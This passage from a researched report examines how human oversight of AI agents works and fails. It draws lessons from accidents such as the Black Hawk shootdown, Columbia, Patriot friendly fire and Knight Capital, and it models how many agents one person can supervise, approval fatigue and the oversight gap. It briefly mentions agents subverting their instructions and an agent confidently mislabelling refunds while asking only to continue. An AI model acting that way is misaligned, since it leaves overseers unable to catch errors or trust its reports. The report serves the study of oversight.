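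The case that comes closest to testing authority itself is a children's intensive care unit at Loma Linda University in California. From 1989 its doctors ran it on principles from this research, including letting whoever had the most relevant expertise make decisions, which at a bedside was often a nurse or a respiratory therapist. Roberts describes the change as a success. After the leadership changed, the unit returned to a more conventional medical hierarchy. *A case of the birth and death of a high reliability healthcare organisation* (Roberts, Madsen, Desai and Van Stralen, 2005) reports that several outcomes then got worse, including deaths and the number of children readmitted to intensive care.

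The reversal makes this case more informative than an ordinary success story, because an improvement that disappears when the practice ends is harder to attribute to general progress in medicine. But the case involved one unit with no comparison group, and Van Stralen had helped introduce the practices whose loss the paper describes. The new leaders also changed more than who made decisions. They relied on fixed protocols, whereas bedside staff had previously worked out problems as they arose, and experienced people may have left along with the doctors who had trained them.

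## How has layered human authority failed?

Accident investigations record, sometimes minute by minute, who knew what while things went wrong, which the field studies of reliable organizations mostly did not. They also have the opposite bias, because nobody opens an inquiry when a second checker catches a mistake. A handful of accidents can therefore show how layered authority fails but not how often. In the four cases below, several people had authority over the same work, and information that might have prevented the loss was already within their reach.

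### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

In April 1994 an American-led coalition was patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On April 14 two American F-15 fighters flew in ahead of the day's other aircraft to make sure the zone was clear. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS radar aircraft was flying nearby over Turkey the whole time, with a crew whose job was to identify unknown aircraft and direct friendly ones.

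An officer aboard the AWACS, called the Airborne Command Element, had the power to stop the fighters. He served as the "eyes and ears" of the director of operations on the ground. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the written rules let him call off an engagement with an unknown aircraft and made his decision final. The Air Force's accident board had reported that he had no decision-making authority, relying on the account of a commander who had left the post days before the shootdown. So even senior people in the operation disagreed about who could have stopped the shootdown.

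The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone, and their equipment picked up signals identifying the helicopters as friendly, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the aircraft were too close together on the screen to tell apart. The fighter pilots twice radioed that they had unknown contacts, but nobody on the AWACS told them about the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews did not hear these calls because they were on a different radio frequency.

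The pilots had reason to believe that the command officer was listening and would speak up if something was wrong. He was listening, but he was considering whether the helicopters were bait for an Iraqi trap, and he expected the pilots to state their intentions or ask for guidance before they fired. The AWACS crew believed that Army helicopters were not their job. Investigators asked the controllers' supervising officer who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, and he replied, "No one is responsible," according to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. Scott Snook titled his discussion of this crew "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is" in *Friendly Fire*, the main scholarly study of the case.

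The two pilots were also meant to check each other. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, identified them as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman looked for two or three seconds and answered "Tally two". He later stated that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the accident board concluded that the lead pilot had reasonably taken the answer as confirmation. Neither pilot noticed the misunderstanding. The check failed even though the wingman, a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron, outranked the lead pilot, a captain.

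A week earlier, the same arrangement had worked. The command officer on duty heard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft, judged that it was outside the zone and possibly bait, and told them to stop. They ignored him several times and turned back only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or go home. That evening, several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations supported him and told the F-15 representative that the command officer's word was final. His authority to stop an attack was very clear on paper, but using it had required repeated orders and brought complaints afterwards. Sailors on a carrier's flight deck, by contrast, can expect praise for a justified stop. There is no evidence that the complaints made anyone hesitate on April 14.

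The pilots could also have taken more time. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refueled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. The task force commander suspected that the pilots had rushed out of rivalry with the pilots of two F-16s, who were due 10 to 15 minutes behind them and would have had their own chance at a kill.

GAO thought it was hard to predict whether a direct call to the command officer would have changed the outcome. Some of the later corrections look more dependable because they gave pilots the information without requiring anyone to intervene. Commanders began to include the Black Hawks' flight times in the daily schedule, which had listed the flights "as required". They also gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters. Either change might well have prevented the shootdown.

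Snook's explanation for how the organization got into this state is *practical drift*. While groups work separately, each adapts the written rules to its own needs, and nothing goes wrong until they have to work together, each still expecting the others to follow the original rules. Black Hawk pilots, for example, routinely used the wrong one of two identification codes inside the zone, and nobody had told them to change it. (That particular mistake probably didn't cause the accident. By GAO's account, the fighters' equipment should have shown a reply whichever code the helicopters used.)

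### Photographs of Columbia

The shuttle *Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, according to a NASA case study (2013). When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere two weeks later, hot gas entered through the hole the foam had made and melted the wing from the inside. The shuttle broke up, and seven astronauts died.

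NASA learned of the strike from film the day after launch. The film didn't show how bad the damage was, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident board's account of the flight, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, lists three separate requests for such images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

The managers who ran the mission held the authority. Their chair asked who had a formal requirement for the photographs, found nobody who would confirm one, and ended the effort to get them. The engineers analyzing the strike wanted the photographs, but they had sent their request through the engineering department instead of the shuttle program, and managers took it for a preference. The engineers then learned that they would have to show a mandatory need, which required evidence of serious damage. They wanted the photographs to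 get that evidence.

Managers assumed that engineers with a serious concern would press it, and the engineers took the refusal as a decision by people entitled to make it. Both groups also worked in an organization that had grown used to foam strikes. Roberto describes how the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers saw unexpected damage to a seal, but the shuttle came home anyway, and over several flights they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. *Columbia*'s investigators worked with Vaughan and found the same pattern with foam, which had struck shuttles many times before without destroying one.

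NASA also had a separate safety organization that might have sided with the engineers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find it deeply engaged at every level of shuttle management, but found that safety staff in the shuttle program had frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis (*The Accident's Organizational Causes*, 2003).

The most obvious change would have been to let engineers obtain photographs on suspicion alone and make managers justify any refusal. That might have saved the crew. NASA later judged that if managers had learned of the damage within the first week, it could perhaps have launched another shuttle, *Atlantis*, to rescue them, though the attempt would have been risky. But the board also found, according to Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the mission was adequate to determine what the foam had done to the wing,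 even without better images. If so, the photographs mattered mainly because they would have been harder for managers to dismiss than an engineer's estimate.

### Crews who supervised a missile battery

*Columbia*'s managers had days to decide, but in the same year, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defense system, had about a minute. A Patriot battery detects objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically while its crew supervises. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq. They also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen, and tracked another American fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, which matches two out of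 eleven.

The crews had the authority to hold fire but lacked a good reason to use it, because the software had classified the British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the American Hornet as a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The pilots and the controllers who managed the airspace knew these were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the incidents. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that identification equipment had performed poorly, and that the military could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

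According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Army Research Laboratory's assessment, blamed unwarranted trust in the automation. The crews that commanders were counting on to catch the machine's mistakes had learned to rely on it.

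Such trust is easy to acquire. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 40,000 sorties during the invasion, so two fatal misclassifications amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. A crew could supervise a battery for the entire war without seeing the software make that mistake, so it would have little reason to expect one.

The Defense Science Board wanted crews to play a greater part in choosing targets, which is reasonable but not enough. If the Army had let the battery fire automatically only at ballistic missiles and required a person to approve everything else, that might have saved the Tornado, but not the Hornet, which the software misclassified as a ballistic missile. Such a rule relies on the same classification that the crew is there to check. A direct link to the airspace controllers would probably have helped more, because it would have given the crew evidence from outside the Patriot's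 own software.

People higher up had known about the identification problem for years. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a thorough fix. So the crews were also making up for a fault that the people with the authority to repair it had left in place.

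### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it was updating the software that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC, the American markets regulator, traced the failure that followed to a technician who copied the new code to only seven of eight servers (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight did not require anyone to review the work.

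The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders accidentally activated it. The function had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest the function. When the market opened on August 1, the server began sending orders and did not stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight lost over $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it.

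Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees, each naming the router and the old function. But nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. However, their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. The account also collected positions from several sources, which made it hard to see where they were coming from. Most importantly, the screen wasn't connected to the system that was sending the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed the account's limit in about a second.

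Knight had no procedure for supervisors to follow in such an incident, so they left it mainly to the technology team, who looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. The engineers had the access they needed to intervene, but they misunderstood the fault and had no rule requiring them to disconnect the system before diagnosing it.

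Each part of the firm seems to have assumed that another part was checking the router. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but did not compare the orders leaving it with those that had entered. The SEC (2013) said when announcing the settlement that Knight, in reviewing its controls, had largely listed the existing ones and made sure they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

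A second technician might have spotted the missing code. But an automatic halt at a preset limit would have been the better safeguard, because it would also have contained faults that nobody had thought of. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. (It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.)

### Does another layer help?

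Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding another checker, the natural response to accidents like these, can backfire. His study of nuclear near misses had made him wary of doing so. He was writing after the September 11 attacks, when experts were urging American nuclear facilities to hire more guards.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. First, a new component can fail in a way that disables all the others. Two engines are safer than one because an aircraft can fly on the survivor, but every additional engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, a newly recruited guard might secretly work for the attackers. Second, people take less care when they know that others are checking too, which Sagan calls social shirking. Third, managers may overcompensate by taking more risks when they feel safer,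 which uses up the margin they have gained.

How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has measured. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that Sagan's example of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective and lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points each time another joins. Under that assumption, effectiveness falls to zero at six guards. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard lowers effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If each guard stops an attack with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of *n* guards stops it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows the result under each assumption.

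| Guards | *p* falls by 15 points per guard | *p* falls by 15% of its value | *p* falls by 5% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption. Bunn also gave reasons why larger groups may do better. For instance, they have enough people to forbid anyone from doing a critical task alone, and one traitor among twenty guards does less harm than one among five.

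*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to suggest that Sagan's mechanisms are not equally dangerous. In the model, guards who shirked made the system less efficient but did not by themselves cause security to fall as the force grew. Infiltrators caused that decline, and shirking made it worse. Ghaffarzadegan lacked real data and chose the model's numbers, so the result shows how the mechanisms could interact, but not how strong they are at any actual plant.

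Experiments give mixed support to the idea of shirking. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had volunteers search images for rare targets, a task modeled on reading mammograms. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, with one person searching after the other. The second person searched for significantly less time than the first if they could see what the first had marked, but Cymek found no sign of shirking if they couldn't. Pairs detected more targets than individuals either way. However, Cymek also cites a study in which two people monitoring an automated chemical plant at the same time together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person did alone. A second person may add least when the task is to watch a machine that is nearly always right.

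The four accidents fit some parts of Sagan's argument better than others. The Patriot is the clearest example of a shared cause, since one misclassification led to errors by both the machine and the people supervising it. The carrier crews who set arresting gear avoided this problem by assigning separate teams to separate engines. Sagan's stronger claim is that an extra layer can do damage. The Patriot crew only failed to correct the machine's error, so the closest example is Knight's technology team, which spread the fault to seven healthy servers.

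The Black Hawk case is the best evidence of shirking, because the pilots, controllers and command officer each left the matter to someone else. Knight's 97 emails are weaker evidence, since staff generally ignored messages of that type and a single recipient might have ignored them too. Another spacecraft, NASA's Genesis probe, is a better example than Knight. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) mentions that the probe crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake, but he offers no evidence for that.

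The four cases show little sign of overcompensation. The closest is *Challenger*, where engineers accepted damage to the seals partly because they thought the design had enough redundancy to cope. GAO's interviews suggest that the F-15 pilots fired as soon as they did because of rivalry and poor discipline, though they may instead have expected the AWACS to correct them.

None of the accidents shows that fewer layers would have been safer. Without an AWACS, the F-15 pilots would still have misidentified the helicopters, and nobody would have called off the attack that was stopped a week earlier. Sagan's warning against counting checkers as if they were independent is better supported. A layer is more useful when its members have their own information and know which decisions are theirs.

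### Five patterns of failure

The accidents provide evidence of at least five patterns of failure, and each could occur in the company using 40 agents to move its payment records.

| What goes wrong | Where it happened | How it could happen in the payment migration |
|---|---|---|
| The person with the knowledge thinks the problem belongs to someone else | Black Hawks | The database owner knows about paired refunds but assumes that the operator's instructions cover them |
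| Someone with a doubt must prove the danger before they can investigate it | *Columbia* | The executive won't allow a pause to inspect the records until the operator shows that some are wrong |
| The overseer sees only the conclusions of the system they are overseeing | Patriot | The operator approves a deletion because the subagent reports that its totals match |
| Warnings arrive, but nobody has to act on them and nothing stops automatically | Knight | Messages about unusual refunds go to a shared mailbox while the deletions continue |
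| Practice moves away from the rules that other people still rely on | Black Hawks, *Columbia* | The operator starts approving batches unread, while the security lead believes that someone reads each one |

A remedy for one pattern can aggravate another. If the company responds to unread warnings by sending them to more people, each recipient has more reason to think that somebody else will deal with them. If it makes the operator approve every deletion individually but provides only the subagents' reports, the operator is in much the same position as a Patriot crew, with more to review. An automatic halt needs a limit that someone can state in advance. It would have suited Knight, which could have set a limit in dollars, but it is harder to say what limit would have stopped the F-15s.

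## How many agents can one person supervise?

A company that wants people to check its agents' work has to decide how many agents to assign to each person. Managers use the term *span of control* for the number of people or agents that one supervisor can oversee adequately. Robot and drone researchers produced a formula for it about twenty years ago. The formula is a good starting point, but it tends to overestimate the number.

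### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed comparing systems for controlling robots by estimating how many robots one person could keep working, which they called *fan-out*. Fan-out depends on *neglect time*, how long a robot goes on working acceptably after its operator turns away, and *interaction time*, how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

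The derivation takes one step. A robot that runs alone for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of attention has a cycle of *N* + *I* minutes, and its operator is busy with it for only *I* of them. The operator can therefore fit (*N* + *I*) / *I* robots into each cycle, which gives

capacity = *N* / *I* + 1.

If each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, one operator can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents. The operator helps one agent while the other six run, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. Doubling the neglect time raises the capacity to 13, and so does halving the interaction time. By this measure, a report that a person can understand in half the time helps as much as an agent that can work alone for twice as long.

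Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues added the time that a drone spends waiting. A drone may wait because its operator is helping another one, because the operator needs a moment to recall what this one was doing, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. With an average wait of *W* minutes, the formula becomes

capacity = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1.

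Five minutes of waiting cut the capacity in the example from 7 agents to 30/10 + 1 = 4.

Adding *W* to *I* counts every minute a drone waits as a minute of the operator's time. This is accurate when the operator is working out what the drone was doing. When the drone is in a queue, however, the operator is busy elsewhere, and the extra term works more like a penalty for delay. The size of that penalty should depend on how much harm the delay does. A waiting drone burns fuel and may be flying over someone who wants to shoot it down, whereas a coding agent that has paused to ask a question can usually wait with little harm.

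Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) estimated how much the time drones spend waiting for their operator reduces the number one person can control. Participants supervised four identical, independent simulated drones with one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software acted by itself unless the person objected. Including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost track of the situation. The prediction fell by 36% even at the highest level of automation, which should have kept queues short. But these predictions for larger fleets are based on people who supervised only four drones.

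Cummings and Guerlain tested larger numbers directly in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). On a simulator, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, redirecting them toward urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Other studies had found a similar decline in air traffic controllers. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

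### When several agents need help at once

That 70% threshold points to a problem with assigning seven agents to one operator. Seven agents would keep the operator busy every minute, which works only if they need help one at a time. Real agents need help at irregular intervals, so sometimes none needs the operator and sometimes three do at once.

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose neglect times still average 30 minutes and interaction times 5 minutes, but both vary randomly, following exponential distributions (the usual simplifying assumption).

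| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 64% | 4 minutes |
| 7 | 81% | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 96% | 17 minutes |

With six agents the person would be busy 74% of the time, so the 70% threshold allows five.

The calculation still assumes that agents run into problems independently. If an expired login stops all seven agents at once and the operator spends five minutes on each, the last agent waits half an hour before the operator starts on it. A shared problem can also be quicker to fix, since one new login may restart all seven. But the operator has to recognize it as one problem, which is harder if each agent describes it differently.

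The formula works less well for agents that depend on one another. Suppose one agent designs a database, a second writes software to use it and a third tests the software. If the design is wrong, the other two may stop, or they may carry on and produce work that somebody later has to redo. Neglect time is then no longer a property of a single agent, because how long a person can safely ignore the first agent depends on what the other two are doing with its design. Correcting the first agent also takes longer the more the others have built on that design.

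Finally, neglect time ends when the work stops being acceptable, which may be well before the agent asks for help. An agent that confidently mistakes refunds for duplicates asks only for permission to continue, so a company that measured neglect time by the gaps between requests would wrongly conclude that this agent needed very little supervision.

### What Anthropic's employees do with their agents

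The most detailed figures on people who run many agents come from Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce. Agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and 19 in the research departments, but these ratios don't measure how many agents each person supervised. According to a Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that employees had started themselves, left out waits longer than 30 minutes, added up the time of all the subagents, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. An employee who runs ten subagents for an hour therefore adds ten hours to the total, though they may be following a single conversation with an orchestrator.

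Other agents run without an employee directing them. Counting both kinds, agent hours first exceeded human hours in March, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. That would be a serious problem by the standards of the drone studies, but an agent does no damage while it waits. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether the business needs its agents to be busy (Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). A company that considers idle agents a waste has a reason to remove the points at which they stop and ask.

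The requests also arrive in no useful order. One engineer compared the agents to children, one of whom announces that "it's an emergency that my juice box is opened" in the same tone as another who has cut a finger. Hochstein connects this with an older finding about automation, that a machine needs information about what the people around it are doing to interrupt them sensibly. Working out which agent to help first therefore also takes up the operator's attention.

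Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They assumed 0.75 words per token (the unit in which a model produces text) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
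| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that speed, 424 hours of reading comes to more than six million words. A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not read it all in a week, even without sleeping.

Nobody needs to read all of this output. Much of it is likely to be intermediate work, and managers don't read every draft their human employees throw away either. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking whether code is correct usually takes much longer than reading it. The figures are best taken as evidence that people must be choosing what to review, and that in engineering they review a small part of the output.

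The selection hasn't obviously made the code worse. In *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, Wilmers and colleagues compared code by agents with code the same person had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often people deleted or reversed it. This is fairly good evidence about ordinary bugs, because the comparison holds the person and the kind of code constant. It is weak evidence about mistakes nobody notices, since people don't reverse a change they believe is correct.

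Employees respond to the volume by doing what the study calls *meta-work*, such as writing reusable instructions for agents, building dashboards to watch them, and having one agent review another or sort other agents' requests. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. The infrastructure department had the highest share, at 29%. These figures don't show how much of the working day employees spend on meta-work. An automated classifier produced them from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries, so the growth is more trustworthy than the exact level.

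Meta-work can raise a person's capacity if it shortens the time each agent needs, but it also creates more to oversee. For example, someone who builds an agent to sort requests has to check whether it sorts them well, and the formula has no term for this checking.

All of these figures come from one company, which also sells the agents. Its workforce tripled within a year, so the effects of agents are hard to separate from those of growth. It also published totals without the underlying data. An employee quoted in the study described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude, Anthropic's model, for everything. People elsewhere may well run fewer agents and read more of what the agents produce.

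Outside checks on such figures have only begun. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic reported how well it oversees its agents' actions, among other things, and said it planned to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor measures like these. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

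### Approving less and interrupting more

Few supervisors approve every action for long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to study how users' habits change with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

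Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

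That seems plausible, though the numbers also fit less favorable explanations. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and so has less need to interrupt, which means part of the increase may come from switching approvals off. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who distrusted the agent have probably stopped using it. And people often interrupt for reasons other than danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

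The agent also decides when a person gets involved. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. When an agent stops because it is unsure, its supervisor doesn't have to notice the problem, and noticing problems was the largest source of delay in the drone experiment. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation.

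People were less involved when the work was harder. They were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that agents took on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures come from Anthropic's business customers, whose agents Anthropic can observe only one action at a time. Claude did all the classifying.

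The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, when half of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Interrupting works quite well when one person is watching one agent for that long, but someone supervising seven agents is usually looking at a different one when an agent needs to be interrupted.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

The alternative, having a person approve every action, may lead to what Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that approving can become a habit. The percentage alone can't establish that, because an attentive person would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. To tell attention from habit, a company would have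 to insert some requests that ought to be refused and count how many users approve.

If reviewers do get fatigued, asking them for approval more often can make work less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions a person must approve. One sends its reviewer 5 requests, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends 300, and by the end its reviewer is approving everything, including a malicious action.

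A hypothetical example shows when the guard that asks less would do better. Suppose that one action in 300 is dangerous. The guard that asks about everything will always show it to the reviewer, but after so many requests the reviewer catches only 20% of dangerous actions. If a reviewer who sees five requests catches 90%, the selective guard does better as long as it has more than about a 22% chance of including the dangerous action among its five (0.22 × 0.9 ≈ 0.2). That is easy for a guard that can recognize dangerous actions, but hard if the dangerous action looks routine, as a deletion with matching totals does.

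Agents can ask for approval less often by asking only about actions that nobody can undo. In the February study, Claude judged 0.8% of business customers' agent actions to be irreversible, so a person who approved only those would have far less to read. But a series of reversible steps can add up to something that is hard to reverse, and Claude judged each action in isolation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the fullest case that "oversight degrades the overseer", in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. (Passi also co-wrote the study of the biology laboratory.) They argue that people who rely on agents get fewer chances to practice the skills they need to catch an agent's mistakes. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

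Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reviews other people's studies, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of its argument than for others. The evidence on how people supervise coding agents today is reasonably good. One study it cites found that experienced developers used an agent's plan as a stand-in for what the agent would actually do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sometimes sensible, and they don't show that the developers used to be better at supervising agents.

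Evidence of decline over time comes mostly from long experience with other kinds of automation and from newer research on people who use chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues cite early results in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is not a direct measure of the ability to spot errors. Shibu (2025) reports in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that some of the 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed worried about losing skills. People may know whether they still practice a skill but misjudge how well they could perform it. None of these studies tested the same overseers before and after a year of supervising agents, which would be needed to settle the question.

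Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that if tired people approve bad work, later agents will learn from those approvals, because developers train models partly on human feedback. This is their most worrying claim, but also their most speculative.

In Anthropic's February study, experienced users interrupted more often than beginners, which is some evidence against a general slide into passivity. This finding doesn't show whether anyone's judgment was getting better or worse. The decline in junior hiring may turn out to be a slower but more serious problem. Anthropic's junior hires fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, and Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. On the aircraft carriers, by contrast, nearly everybody was learning one job while teaching another.

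Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include rotating overseers, training them to recognize fatigue, adding pauses at important points and making sure people keep practicing the underlying work. All of these take time away from supervising, so a company that adopted them would have to assign each person fewer agents than the formula allows, at least at first.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

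The number of agents per person means little unless you also know how much checking the work needs and how much it gets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two the *oversight gap*. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do AI research, but the distinction applies more widely.

Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its *oversight capacity*, which is what it could achieve with the expertise, staff and tools it has. If a company has ten people who could check agents' work but assigns them all to building its next product, its capacity stays the same while the gap between the oversight it needs and the oversight it achieves grows. Much of the enthusiasm for agents rests on the idea that they free people for more valuable work, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend the time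 they gain on making AI more capable, which can increase the need for oversight.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with employees. Better agents may also make fewer mistakes. But agents produce more work per hour to review, their errors may be harder to notice, and people who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it.

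Chan and colleagues propose several separate measures rather than a single number for the gap, which has no obvious unit. These include how researchers spend their time, which permissions agents have, and how often agents subvert their instructions. The one that comes closest to measuring the oversight achieved is a retrospective study of how well review worked, which they expect to take the most effort of the measures they recommend for tracking oversight. Anthropic's workforce figures are mostly measures that take less effort to collect. Reading time roughly indicates how much there is to check, and meta-work roughly indicates how much effort people put into managing agents, but neither shows how many serious errors people missed.

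### Where to spend limited attention

A person who can't check everything needs a rule for what to check. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) derives one mathematically. It starts by distinguishing how often an agent's work is right before anyone corrects it from how often it is right afterwards, a distinction that is useful even without the rest of the theory.

If an agent is right a fraction *s* of the time and a reviewer who checks everything catches a fraction *c* of its errors, the finished work is right *s* + (1 − *s*)*c* of the time. In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 67% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so the finished work is 90% correct. A manager who sees only the finished work might conclude that the agent is right 90% of the time and no longer needs a reviewer. If the manager then removed the reviewer, the error rate would rise from 10% to 33%. Azevedo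 calls this *masking*, and recommends deciding how much to trust an agent from its uncorrected work, which requires keeping a record of that work before the reviewer fixes it.

The same reasoning shows how much review a target requires. If the reviewer checks only a fraction *k* of the work, the result is right *s* + *k*(1 − *s*)*c* of the time. To reach a target *p*, the reviewer has to check at least

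*k* = (*p* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*)*c*).

If an agent is right 55% of the time and a reviewer catches 65% of its errors, the reviewer has to check about 85% of the work to reach a target of 80% (*k* = 0.25/0.2925). This assumes that errors are spread evenly over what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who can guess where the errors are could check less.

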